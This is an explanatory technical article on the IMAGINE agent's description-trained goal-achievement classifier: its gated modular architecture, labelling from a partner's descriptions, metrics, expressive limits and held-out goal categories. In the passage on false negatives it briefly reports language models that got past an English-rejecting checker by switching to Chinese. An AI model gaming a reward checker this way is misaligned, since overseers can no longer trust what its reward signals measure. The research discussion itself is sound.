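# Generalization of description-trained goal-achievement classifiers to imagined goals

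## What is a goal-achievement classifier, and why must it judge goals nobody has described?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the function that picks its actions, to collect more reward. In the standard setup, one fixed reward function defines one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning extends this to many tasks. The policy takes both the state and a goal as input, so a single network can learn to fetch a cup or open a door, depending on the goal.

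An agent needs a check for whether it has met a goal, and engineers usually write that check by hand. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives the common form. A function φ turns the current state into an "achieved goal" φ(s), such as the position of a block. The reward is 0 if φ(s) lies within a small distance ε of the target g, and −1 otherwise. This works well when the goal is a set of coordinates. It doesn't work for a goal like "grow any blue object", because many different states satisfy it and there is no single target to measure distance from. For goals expressed in language, the check becomes a yes-or-no question about the state, which a classifier can answer.

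A goal-achievement classifier is a learned function that takes a state (or a history of states) and a goal sentence and outputs whether the goal is met. Its output serves as the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a compact code, in practice a vector of numbers, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The classifier determines what counts as achieving the goal, while the policy chooses the actions to get there. Either can fail without the other. A classifier may recognise a grown tree when the policy has no way to grow one, or a policy may be very good at producing an outcome that the classifier has mislabelled.

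Most goal-conditioned agents receive their goals from an experimenter. An autotelic agent (from the Greek words for "self" and "goal") sets its own goals and pursues them without external reward. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) adds that such an agent learns from its own signals. The survey also counts agents that only choose among goals an engineer has defined, using the engineer's reward function. To go beyond the engineer's list, an agent must also learn to check whether a goal has been achieved, which requires labelled examples. An earlier system, AGILE, learned a reward classifier for language goals from a dataset prepared by experts, but it did not generate its own goals.

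Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, used descriptions of what the agent has just done as labels. Their agent, IMAGINE, acts in a small simulated world. After each attempt, a social partner describes the outcome in a simple language but gives no commands or rewards. The partner is a hand-written program that stands in for a caregiver. Colas and colleagues argue that people find such descriptions easier to give than instructions, especially when nobody knows in advance what the agent might achieve.

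### The Playground world

The IMAGINE agent acts in Playground, a flat square where it moves a hand that can grip objects. Each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, food and water. A fifth category, "living thing", covers both animals and plants. Every object is red, blue or green, and its exact shade, size and position are random.

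The agent receives a list of features rather than pixels. The list covers its own body and each object: type, position, colour, size, and whether the hand is holding the object. The agent also receives the change in every feature since the start of the episode, which it needs to tell a lion that has grown from one that was already large. No feature encodes an object's category. A lion's features identify it as a lion, but the word "animal" appears only in the descriptions, so the classifier has to learn from them which types the word covers.

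The language uses three predicates: go, grasp and grow. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only when it brings them water, and furniture never grows.

| Sentence pattern | Example | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| go + one of nine zones | go bottom left | 9 |
| grasp + a colour or "any" + an object type or category | grasp red cat | 148 |
| grasp any + a colour + thing | grasp any blue thing | 3 |
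| grow + a colour or "any" + a living type, or "animal", "plant" or "living thing" | grow green animal | 92 |
| grow any + a colour + thing | grow any red thing | 3 |

Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals, though their printed grammar yields 255, a difference that affects nothing else. The partner describes only some of these goals and never mentions 64 held-out ones. The held-out goals were chosen so that nearly all their words also appear in goals the partner does describe, but in different combinations.

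### One cycle of IMAGINE

The agent starts each episode by choosing a goal. Until it receives its first description, it has no sentences and pursues random vectors. After that, it draws from its known goals, which are sentences taken from descriptions. Once the experimenters switch imagination on, it draws with equal probability from known goals and from imagined goals, which it has composed itself. It passes the chosen sentence to the partner, who arranges the scene to suit. If the goal mentions a red cat, the partner includes one, and if the goal begins with "grow", the partner adds a suitable supply. The partner fills the remaining places with random objects.

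The policy then acts until the episode ends, and the agent stores every step in memory. Suppose the agent finishes with a red lion in its hand. Seven grasping sentences are now true. Six combine "red" or "any" with "lion", "animal" or "living thing", and the seventh is "grasp any red thing". The partner utters five of them, because "grasp red animal" and "grasp any animal" are among the held-out goals. The partner may also describe where the hand is. The agent strips the opening "you" from each description and adds the sentence to its known goals if it is new.

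These descriptions also supply the labels for the classifier. Each sentence the partner says is paired with the final state as a positive example, and each known goal the partner leaves out is paired with it as a negative one. Inferring that an omitted goal was not achieved is safe only because the partner is, by default, accurate, exhaustive and always present, which would be hard for a human caregiver. Every 1,200 episodes, the agent retrains the classifier, together with the network that turns sentences into vectors, on the accumulated pairs.

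Next, the agent updates its list of imagined goals using a word-substitution rule. IMAGINE then trains the policy with hindsight replay, a standard technique that reuses old experience by changing the goal attached to it. If the agent tries to reach the top of the square but ends up with a cat in its hand, the attempt fails at "go top" but can still help the policy learn "grasp any cat". For each stored step that it replays, IMAGINE scans 40 candidate goals, both known and imagined, and half of the time it picks one that the classifier accepts for that state, if there is one. The classifier then supplies the reward for the substituted goal, and the policy learns from the relabeled step. The policy is trained every two episodes, so it goes through many rounds of learning with each version of the classifier.

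### How the agent imagines a goal

Other autotelic agents can also invent goals, for instance by training a generative model on the states they have visited and sampling new targets from it. In their survey, Colas and colleagues argue that such targets stay within the range of what the agent has already encountered, which limits what it can discover. Goals described in language can go beyond that range, because an agent can combine a few known words to describe many outcomes it has never produced.

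The rule that IMAGINE uses is simple. When two known sentences differ in exactly one word, the agent treats the two differing words as interchangeable. It then substitutes interchangeable words for one another in the sentences it knows and keeps whatever is new. Take three known goals:

- grasp red lion
- grow red lion
- grasp green tree

"Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in their first word, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as equivalent. "Grasp green tree" differs from "grasp red lion" in two words, so it adds no equivalence, but the agent can still replace "grasp" with "grow" to produce "grow green tree". The same replacement in "grasp red lion" produces "grow red lion", which the agent discards because it already knows it.

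"Grow green tree" is an achievable goal, but the partner never mentions it. The partner never describes plant growth using the plants' own names.

The rule uses only words, so it also produces a lot of nonsense. It turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is grammatical but impossible in Playground. It also treats "red" and "any" as interchangeable because of "grasp red cat" and "grasp any cat", and so turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". The rule generates 136 new sentences from the full set of goals that the partner describes, and Colas and colleagues count 56 of them as achievable held-out goals. They put the achievable share at 45 per cent, although 56 out of 136 is 41 per cent. The rule cannot produce the other eight held-out goals because they all contain the word "flower", which occurs in no description.

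The agent does not filter out impossible goals before pursuing them. In the demonstrations that Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) posted with the paper, it tries and fails to grow a piece of furniture, and it sets itself the meaningless goal of going "left-right".

### What a wrong verdict does to the policy

When the agent pursues "grow green tree", the classifier has no examples of that goal to learn from. It has no positive examples because the partner never utters the sentence, and no negative examples because the agent infers those only for known goals, which this sentence never becomes. The classifier has to judge the goal using only what it learned from other sentences, with "grow" learned from lions and cats, "green" from sofas, and "tree" from the hand holding one.

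Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers call this ability systematic generalization, which means correctly handling new combinations of parts that were each learned in other combinations. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. They train an agent to find every object in a set but lift only some of them, then ask it to lift the others. This test is zero-shot, meaning the agent has had no training on the goal being tested. Hill and colleagues test the policy, but in IMAGINE the classifier has to generalize first, because what the policy learns about an imagined goal depends on the classifier's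 outputs.

Those verdicts can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the classifier has learned the word "tree" only from grasping sentences and accepts "grow green tree" whenever the hand closes on a green tree. This false positive rewards the policy for grabbing the tree, so it learns to do that instead of fetching water. Hindsight replay makes the problem worse because it searches the candidate goals for ones the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. If the classifier instead rejects the goal even when the tree has grown, this false negative gives the policy no reward for succeeding. The policy then has to rely on whatever carries over from learning to grow animals.

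Evidence from other kinds of agent suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examines reward models that check whether an agent is following a written instruction. The researchers used a simulated reward model with access to a game's internal state, so that they could control its errors. False positive rewards slowed learning considerably. Agents that received them did worse than agents with no instruction reward at all, which is what a reward model that missed every success would give. The study used a different task and a different learning algorithm from IMAGINE, so it is evidence that false positives also do more harm there, but it gives little indication of how much more.

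The harm a false negative does depends on whether the learner can avoid it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies language models that learn from automatic checkers. When one checker rejected every answer written in English, training slowed down and then recovered, because the models found outputs that the checker would accept; one of them switched to Chinese. If a checker rejects everything in some domain, the models have no acceptable output to find there, and training on that domain can at best plateau. IMAGINE's policy would have the same problem if its classifier rejected "grow green tree" in every state. For "grow red lamp", however, constant rejection is correct, and the policy loses only the time it spends trying.

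### Measuring the classifier and the policy

Accuracy, the share of a classifier's answers that are right, is nearly useless for judging a goal-achievement classifier, because in almost every pairing of a state with a goal, the state does not achieve the goal. The agent with the red lion in its hand had satisfied seven grasping goals and perhaps a few about its position, out of about 250. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right at least about 95 per cent of the time, but it would never reward the agent.

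Two other measures look only at the positives. Precision is the share of the classifier's "yes" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly achieved cases that it accepts. Writing TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Either is easy to inflate at the other's expense. A classifier that accepts everything has perfect recall, and one that accepts only the most obvious case may have perfect precision. As *An Adjusted Nearest Neighbor Algorithm Maximizing the F-Measure from Imbalanced Data* (2019) explains, researchers who work with scarce positives therefore usually combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

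F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 state-goal pairs, of which 50 are truly positive. It answers "yes" 40 times and is right in 30 of those cases, so its precision is 30/40, or 0.75. It misses 20 of the 50 positives, so its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. Its F1 is 60/(60 + 10 + 20), about 0.67. Its accuracy is 97 per cent, barely above the 95 per cent of a classifier that always answers "no", whose F1 is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies nearer to the smaller of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. However, F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike. If false positives are in fact more damaging, two classifiers with the same F1 could differ considerably in how well they train a policy.

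(In the IMAGINE paper "precision" also has a second meaning, the share of imagined goals that are achievable. That is a property of the substitution rule and has nothing to do with the classifier's verdicts.)

The measure for the policy is its success rate, the share of test episodes in which it achieves the goal. Colas and colleagues run 30 episodes per goal and average over goals, so a policy that grows the green tree in 24 of its 30 attempts scores 0.8 on that goal. *MAGELLAN* (2025) uses the same measure for a later autotelic agent built on a language model, in a text world that also has grasping and growing goals, along with many impossible ones. A low success rate on an imagined goal doesn't show whether the policy learned poorly or the classifier gave it wrong verdicts during training.

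## How does IMAGINE's classifier learn from descriptions and decide whether a goal is met?

Suppose an episode ends with a red tree in the agent's hand. "Grasp red tree" is one of the held-out goals, so the partner never utters it. The partner does utter "grasp any tree" and "grasp any red thing", among others. The agent turns what it hears, and what it doesn't hear, into labels for that final state:

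| Sentence | Label for this state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| grasp any tree | met | the partner utters it |
| grasp red plant | met | the partner utters it |
| grasp any red thing | met | the partner utters it |
| grasp green tree | not met | known goal that the partner leaves out |
| grasp red cat | not met | known goal that the partner leaves out |
| grasp red tree | none | held out, so it never becomes a known goal |
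| grow green tree | none | held out, so it never becomes a known goal |

Late in training the agent knows about 190 goals, so one final state gives fewer than ten positives and roughly 180 negatives.

The partner withholds the sentence "grasp red tree", but the agent can still grasp red trees. The classifier's memory therefore contains states in which the agent holds a red tree, each with labels for other sentences. The classifier has to interpret a new sentence for a kind of state already in its memory.

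Only the partner's labels enter this memory, so the classifier never trains on its own outputs for imagined goals. This keeps it from reinforcing its own mistakes, but it also means that no training example directly corrects a wrong output for "grow green tree". That output can change only as a side effect of training on other sentences.

Treating omitted goals as failures requires a partner whose descriptions are exhaustive, so Colas and colleagues also tried a partner who gives one positive and one explicitly negative description per episode, or does so in only half of the episodes. With this sparser feedback, agents that imagined goals succeeded on held-out goals about as often as agents that heard exhaustive descriptions but imagined no goals. The method therefore still works with two labels per episode instead of about 190, but loses roughly as much performance as imagination had added.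 These results measure the policy's success rate, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the classifier.

### Keeping the positives from disappearing

Positive examples are scarce, especially for some goals. In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper on the same classifier, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) first collected 50,000 episodes from an agent that acted at random. These included few positive examples for some goals, and a classifier trained on them did poorly. The researchers got usable data only by collecting another 50,000 episodes from an agent that had already learned to act, with a classifier training alongside it. IMAGINE trains the classifier and the policy together from scratch, so the classifier's training depends on the policy reaching varied outcomes, which in turn depends on rewards from the classifier.

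IMAGINE trains its classifier on batches of 512 examples drawn from memory. Each batch must include every known goal at least once, and a fifth of the examples for each goal must be positive. With about 190 known goals, a batch has room for fewer than three examples per goal, so that proportion can hold only on average over many batches. Without these rules, almost all examples of a rare goal such as "grasp red cat" would be labelled "not met", and the network could keep its error low by always predicting "not met" for that goal.

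By Bayes' rule, the extra positives also make the classifier more likely to judge a goal met. If a goal is true in 2 per cent of states, training with 20 per cent positives multiplies the odds of "yes" by about twelve. An ambiguous state that the network scores at 0.5 then has only about an 8 per cent chance of meeting the goal. This should matter little for known goals, since the label in Playground follows exactly from the state and a well-trained network should give few ambiguous scores. There may be more ambiguity for a sentence that never had a label, and the classifier would then tend to produce false positives. This is an inference from the sampling rule, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

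Each retraining runs for at most 100 batches. IMAGINE sets aside a sample of one fifth of the last 1,200 episodes and computes the F1 score on it after each batch. Training ends early if the score fails to improve ten times in a row. The sample has labels only for known goals, so the rule picks a good stopping point for those. Further training could still help or hurt performance on the held-out goals, and the agent cannot detect either effect.

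### The equation

Colas and colleagues call their design modular attention. For a state s with N objects and a goal sentence g, the classifier computes

R(s, g) = OR over i = 1, …, N of NN(s_obj(i) ⊙ α^g)

Here s_obj(i) is a list of features for object i, and α^g is a list of the same length computed from the goal sentence. ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. NN is a neural network that outputs a probability for each object, and OR combines those probabilities into one decision about whether the goal is met.

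An LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, first turns the sentence into a vector of 100 numbers. Each word enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that word, so at the start "red" is no closer to "blue" than it is to "tree". The LSTM is trained only on the classifier's errors. The policy uses the same sentence vectors, so each retraining of the classifier also changes part of the policy's input.

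A single layer converts the sentence vector into the gate α^g. For each entry of the gate, the layer takes a weighted sum of the vector's 100 numbers and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entry near 1 leaves the corresponding feature almost unchanged, and an entry near 0 nearly removes it. The gate depends only on the sentence, so it is the same for every object in the scene.

Each object's feature list combines the object's features with those of the agent's body. The object's type takes up 32 entries, one for each type in Playground, with a 1 in the matching entry and zeros elsewhere. These entries and the other features make 42 numbers. Another 42 record how each has changed since the episode began, for a total of 84.

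The gated list goes into the shared network, which has the same weights for every object. The network outputs p_i, the probability that object i meets the goal. In effect, it classifies scenes with only one object. The last step is the OR, which counts the whole scene as meeting the goal if p_i exceeds 0.5 for any object.

A strict OR would block learning. Neural networks learn by measuring how a small change in each weight would change the error, but a small change in p_i usually leaves the OR's yes-or-no output unchanged. Colas and colleagues therefore trained a separate network in advance to imitate the OR. Its output varies smoothly, so the error signal can pass back through it to the shared network, the gate and the LSTM.

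The classifier also has to learn from the error signal which object a description refers to, because the partner says "you grasp any tree" without pointing at anything. A negative label means that every object in the scene must score low, while a positive label means only that at least one must score high. The classifier can learn which one because, over many scenes, a grasped tree is the only thing always present when the label is positive.

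The classifier can judge all three predicates one object at a time, even though "go top" involves no object and "grow" involves two. "Go top" works because every object's list of features includes those of the hand, so all three copies of the network can give the same answer. "Grow" involves the plant and the water, but the plant's own features include its change in size, which is enough to recognise that it has grown. The classifier doesn't have to learn what makes the plant grow, although the policy does.

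The overall plan comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, who studied functions whose input is a set, so that the order of the elements should make no difference. They proved that such a function always has the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

where φ processes each element x separately, the results are added, and ρ processes the total. The proof covers elements drawn from a countable collection; for continuous features such as positions, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. In practice φ and ρ are neural networks. Zaheer and colleagues also note that φ can take extra information as a second input, which in IMAGINE is the goal. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, credits this work with setting out the main design principles for networks of this kind. IMAGINE's policy keeps the sum, while its classifier uses the OR in its place.

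### "Grasp red tree" in a scene with three objects

A small example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. The agent is holding a red tree, and a red cat and a green tree are on the ground. Suppose the gate for "grasp red tree" has the following entries:

- 0.05 for the type "tree" and 0.95 for every other type
- 0.1 for the red colour channel and 0.9 for the green and blue channels
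- 0.95 for the feature that records whether the object is in the hand
- 0 for everything else

The gate is nearly closed for "tree" and for red, the type and colour that the sentence names. A matching object therefore has almost nothing left in its type and colour features after gating, and anything that does remain there is a sign of a mismatch.

A simple formula can stand in for the shared network. It takes the gated in-hand feature and subtracts what remains of type and colour:

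score = in hand − type − colour

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (score − 0.3)))

The red tree has colour values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for red, green and blue. After gating, these become 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.27. The cat's values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the green tree's are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Object | Type after gating | Colour after gating | In hand after gating | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
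| red tree, in the hand | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| red cat, on the ground | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.30 | below 0.01 |
| green tree, on the ground | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.05 | below 0.01 |

One object scores above 0.5, so the OR returns "yes".

If the agent instead holds the red cat while the red tree lies on the ground, the classifier rejects the scene because a single object has to meet all the conditions. The tree scores −0.32 because it isn't in the hand, and the cat scores −0.35 because it has the wrong type. Both probabilities are about 0.04, so the OR returns "no". A classifier that only checked whether the scene contained something red, a tree and an object in the hand would accept it.

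To judge "grow red tree", the gate could keep the same type and colour entries open, close the in-hand entry and open the one for change in size. The formula would need one more term for growth, but could then serve both goals without further change.

### What the trained gates look like

The closed entry for "tree" in this example follows a pattern that Colas and colleagues found when they plotted the gates of a trained classifier. When a sentence names an object type, the gate suppresses that type and lets the others through. When it names a category, the gate suppresses every type in the category. The types that the classifier has learned to count as animals therefore show up in the gate as a set of closed entries. (The treatment of colour in the example is invented by analogy.)

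For other sentences, the gate lets through the features they depend on. For "go top", it highlights the hand's vertical position, and for "grow" goals, the change in the object's size. The policy's own gate also lets through the object's position for "grow" goals, which makes sense because the policy has to bring supplies to the object, while the classifier only has to check the result. Colas and colleagues plotted these gates for one training run, so the patterns may differ in other runs.

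They also made a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors from one run. Sentences cluster mainly by predicate and then by colour, with little visible grouping by object type or category. The full vectors must still contain some information about type, though, because the gate computes its type entries from them alone. Reducing 100 dimensions to two can easily lose that information.

Gated attention comes from Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, where it shows the opposite pattern. Their agent moves through rooms built on the video game Doom and follows instructions such as "Go to the green torch". One network turns the image into 64 feature maps, each a grid showing where some visual feature appears. Another turns the instruction into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, each multiplying one map. In the trained agent,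 particular numbers go up when the instruction names particular objects, such as one for "armor" and another for "pillar". None of these goes up for the word "object", which fits any type.

The network can use either pattern to determine whether the type matches. In IMAGINE, one of an object's 32 type entries is 1 and the rest are 0, so gating leaves at most one nonzero type feature, the gate's value for the object's own type. Either a low or a high value can indicate a match, as long as the shared network learns which one does.

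### Why this should help with new combinations

The goal enters the equation only through the gate. The shared network doesn't receive the sentence itself, so two sentences with the same gate always produce the same output for a given scene. The classifier can therefore represent a goal only as a list of features to keep or suppress.

This is a severe restriction. The gate's entries lie between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a feature but can't reverse its sign or add anything where the feature is zero. "Go top" and "go bottom" both depend on the hand's vertical position, and if the gate opened only that entry for both, the classifier couldn't tell them apart. But the hand always starts at (0, 0), so its position always equals its change in position. The gate could therefore open one of these for "top" and the other for "bottom", and the shared network could treat high values of the first and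 low values of the second as success. Training may have found a different solution, but it too would have to distinguish the goals only by how much the gate shrinks each feature.

The restriction is also a plausible reason why the classifier handles new combinations well. The following explanation is an inference from the equation, and Colas and colleagues did not test it step by step. Predicate, colour and type correspond to separate parts of the feature list. The classifier can learn from "grasp green tree" which type entry to close, from "grasp red cat" how to set the colour entries, and from both to open the in-hand entry. If each word controls its own entries, the classifier can produce the right gate for "grasp red tree" without any example of that sentence.

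Suppressing the named type helps further, because it hides the type being judged from the shared network. When the goal is "grasp red cat", a red cat in the hand reaches the network with its type features close to zero, and the same happens to a red tree in the hand when the goal is "grasp red tree". The two inputs are almost the same, so what the network learned from cats applies to trees. If a match left a 1 in the entry for the matching type, as in the Doom agent's pattern, the network could still distinguish cats from trees and learn a different rule for each.

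Sharing one network among the objects has a similar effect. A flat architecture receives all the objects in a single list and has different weights for each position, so it would have to learn what a tree looks like separately for each one. Colas and colleagues tried a flat classifier, and it did much worse on both known and held-out goals.

The equation does not guarantee that each word controls only its own entries. The LSTM encodes the whole sentence, so it could give "red tree" a vector that has little to do with its vectors for "red cat" and "green tree". The single layer after it would then produce a gate that fits neither word. Training encourages a consistent encoding of each word, because the same weights must handle about 190 sentences built from the same few words, but it does not directly constrain the encoding of sentences that nobody utters.

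The evidence for the gate in particular is mixed. Chaplot and colleagues compared it with the usual method, concatenation, which joins the instruction's vector to the image features. They used reinforcement learning to train one agent with each method on 55 instructions, then tested both agents on 15 more that combined attributes and objects in new ways.

| Setting | Trained instructions, gate | Trained instructions, concatenation | New instructions, gate | New instructions, concatenation |
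|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: fixed positions, all objects in view | 100% | 100% | 81% | 80% |
| Medium: random positions, all objects in view | 89% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Hard: the agent may have to search for the objects | 83% | 24% | 73% | 12% |

The medium setting gives the best evidence for the gate, since the gated agent's lead over the agent with concatenation grows from 9 points on trained instructions to 21 on new ones. In the easy setting, both agents mastered the trained instructions and did equally well on the new ones. The gap is largest in the hard setting, but the agent with concatenation had hardly learned the trained instructions, so its failure on new ones is weak evidence about recombination. These figures all come from policies that work from images, and a classifier that works from a structured list of features might gain more or less from a gate.

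Replacing IMAGINE's gate with concatenation in a flat architecture made no significant difference, and Colas and colleagues kept the gate because it is easier to interpret. They did not report the same replacement in the modular architecture, where the argument above applies. One reviewer of their NeurIPS paper asked for more ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time), such as of the object representation. Another wanted a comparison with other architectures known to help systematic generalization. Without such experiments, it is hard to say how much of the classifier's success comes from the gate and how much from treating objects separately.

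### What the classifier cannot express

The OR accepts a scene whenever at least one object passes, so the result for a scene depends only on the result each object would get if it were alone with the agent's body. The classifier therefore cannot learn several kinds of goal, however long it trains.

The classifier can't recognize goals that depend on relations between objects, such as placing a cat to the left of a tree. Neither a cat alone nor a tree alone meets this goal, so the shared network must return false for each. The OR of the two outputs is then false wherever the objects stand. The classifier can't recognize "grow two trees" either, because the network must return false for one grown tree and therefore returns false for each of two.

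The classifier fails in the opposite direction on "Grow all the plants". It should answer "yes" when the only plant in the scene has grown, and "no" once a second plant that hasn't grown is added. But adding an object can never change an OR from "yes" to "no". For the same reason, the classifier can't handle "leave every tree as it was" or "grow exactly one tree".

Playground's language includes none of these. Its sentences describe either the hand's position or something that has happened to at least one object, and the single-object OR fits them exactly. This fit is partly by design, since the researchers built both the language and the classifier. Karch and colleagues extended the classifier to relations by giving the shared network two objects at a time, but an OR over pairs still can't express "all".

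A sum could express more than an OR. If each object contributed a 1 when it had grown, the total would be a count, and a further network could compare that count with two or with the number of plants. A sum followed by a network is the general form in *Deep Sets*. However, a sum has a disadvantage when the number of objects changes.

### Scenes with more objects

IMAGINE trains on scenes with three objects. A flat architecture has a fixed-length input, so it can't accept a fourth object, but the modular classifier can apply its shared network to any number of them. Karch and colleagues point out that a perfect OR takes the largest of the per-object probabilities and compares it with 0.5, so the number of objects doesn't affect it. The learned OR may be imperfect, but an exact maximum could replace it after training.

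The policy is more sensitive to the number of objects. It also applies a shared network to each gated object, but it then adds up the results and passes the total to a final network that chooses the action. With ten objects the total has ten terms, but the final network was trained only on totals of three. Karch and colleagues tested a policy trained with three objects in scenes with up to ten. Its success rate stayed reasonable on known goals but fell quickly on held-out goals as objects were added. They suggest varying the number of objects during training.

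Their test measured the policy, so it doesn't show how the classifier behaves in crowded scenes. Even with a perfect OR, the shared network's mistakes would accumulate. Zaheer and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a network to sum handwritten digits in sets of at most ten images and then tested it on larger sets. With a 1 per cent chance of misreading any one digit, the chance of at least one mistake among N digits is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 40 per cent for 50 digits, which was close to the error rate they observed.

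The same formula gives a rough estimate of IMAGINE's risk of false positives. If the shared network wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the objects that don't meet the goal, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false positive in a scene where no object meets the goal is about 3 per cent with three objects and nearly 10 per cent with ten. The increase would be smaller for "go" goals, because every copy of the network relies on the same features of the hand and the errors would not be independent. False negatives would not accumulate in this way, because rejecting one object never prevents the OR from accepting another.

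## Which goals were held out, and what does each category test?

The 64 held-out goals fall into five categories. In each, Colas and colleagues removed a particular word or combination of words from the partner's descriptions.

| Category | What the partner never says | Example | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colour with object | "blue door", "green dog" or "red tree" | grasp red tree | 4 |
| 2. Unknown word | "flower" | grasp red flower | 8 |
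| 3. Predicate with category | "grasp" with "animal" | grasp any animal | 4 |
| 4. Predicate with object | "grasp" with "fly" | grasp any fly | 4 |
| 5. "Grow" with plants | "grow" with a plant's name, "plant" or "living thing" | grow green tree | 44 |

The objects still appear in scenes, so during training the agent can pick up a fly or a flower and hear other sentences about it. If it holds a red fly, the partner says three sentences about grasping: "grasp red living thing", "grasp any living thing" and "grasp any red thing".

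### What training still teaches about each part

New colour-object pairs require the least generalization. The agent can hold only one object at a time, so it achieves "grasp red tree" exactly when it achieves both "grasp any tree" and "grasp any red thing", and the partner utters both of these descriptions. The same reasoning applies to the blue door and the green dog. "Grow red tree" also contains a new colour-object pair, but Colas and colleagues list it under category 5.

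Categories 3 and 4 both combine "grasp" with a word that the classifier has seen only in goals about growing. "Animal" occurs in only four known goals, such as "grow green animal". From these the classifier can learn which types count as animals, and it must then apply the word to an object in the hand. "Fly" also occurs only with "grow", while "grasp" occurs with the nine other animals. In principle, the known goals determine when "grasp any animal" is true, because a living thing that is not a plant must be an animal, but nothing in training forces the network to draw that inference.

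Category 5 tests transfer in the opposite direction. In the training sentences, the plants' names appear with grasping, and "grow" appears mostly with animals. Colas and colleagues give two reasons why this should be harder than the fly goals: only water makes plants grow, and the held-out combinations cover every plant rather than one type of animal. The need for water is a problem only for the policy, since the classifier just checks the change in size.

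The grammar makes this test less strict in two ways. First, "Grow any red thing" is a known goal that a growing red tree satisfies, so an agent that happens to water a red tree can receive a description of that growth, although the description doesn't name a plant. Second, four of the 44 goals use "living thing", and the agent can meet those by feeding a lion, so only 40 require a plant to grow.

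Colas and colleagues call category 2 "attribute extrapolation" because the agent must extend a colour such as red to a new type of object. The name is misleading because the classifier does learn about the colour of flowers. When the agent holds a red flower, the partner can say "grasp red plant" and "grasp any red thing", but the classifier has no way of learning that the word "flower" refers to that type of object.

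The difficulty arises because the LSTM has separate input weights for each word, and training adjusts them only when the word occurs. The weights for "flower" therefore keep their small random initial values, so the word adds noise to the sentence vector. Karch and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the new word disturbing the encoding. A learner could guess by elimination that "flower" names the only object type whose name it has never encountered, but nothing in IMAGINE's training teaches the network to do so.

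Other tests of this kind usually introduce the tested word during training. A well-known example uses the verb "jump" in SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into action sequences. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) explains that "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, and the test uses it in longer commands. The network has therefore seen what "jump" means before the test. If a classifier has had no such introduction to "flower", its failure on that word is weak evidence about whether it can recombine what it knows.

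### How the counts affect an average

The paper's table lists 4, 8, 4, 4 and 44 goals in categories 1 to 5, a total of 64, while its text gives 6, 4, 4, 4 and 48, a total of 66. The four goals about growing a flower fit both category 2 and category 5, and the text appears to count them under category 5. The 6 for category 1 probably comes from combining each of the three colour-object pairs with both "grasp" and "grow". That would include "grow red tree", which the table lists under category 5, and "grow blue door", which is impossible.

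By the table's count, category 5 contains 69 per cent of the 64 held-out goals. A classifier that scored 1 on categories 1, 3 and 4 and 0 on the other two would average 0.19 over the goals but 0.60 over the five categories. The results by category are more informative than an average over all held-out goals, which mostly measures whether "grow" transfers to plants.

### Familiar words in new combinations

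Colas and colleagues say their held-out set has "null atom divergence" from the known goals, meaning that every word in it also occurs in a known goal. This is false as stated, because "flower" occurs in eight held-out goals and no known ones.

The term comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A system might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar parts in a new way. They argue that a good test should contain only atoms that also occur in training, in similar proportions, while its compounds should differ as much as possible from those in training.

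To measure both, they compare the share p of each item k in the training set with its share q in the test set:

C_α = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1

Each divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no items. The exponent α determines how much the exact proportions matter. If an item's share of the training set falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, its factor p^α falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when α is 0.5, but only from 0.63 to 0.40 when α is 0.1. Compound divergence uses the smaller exponent, so it depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. Keysers and colleagues recommend an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

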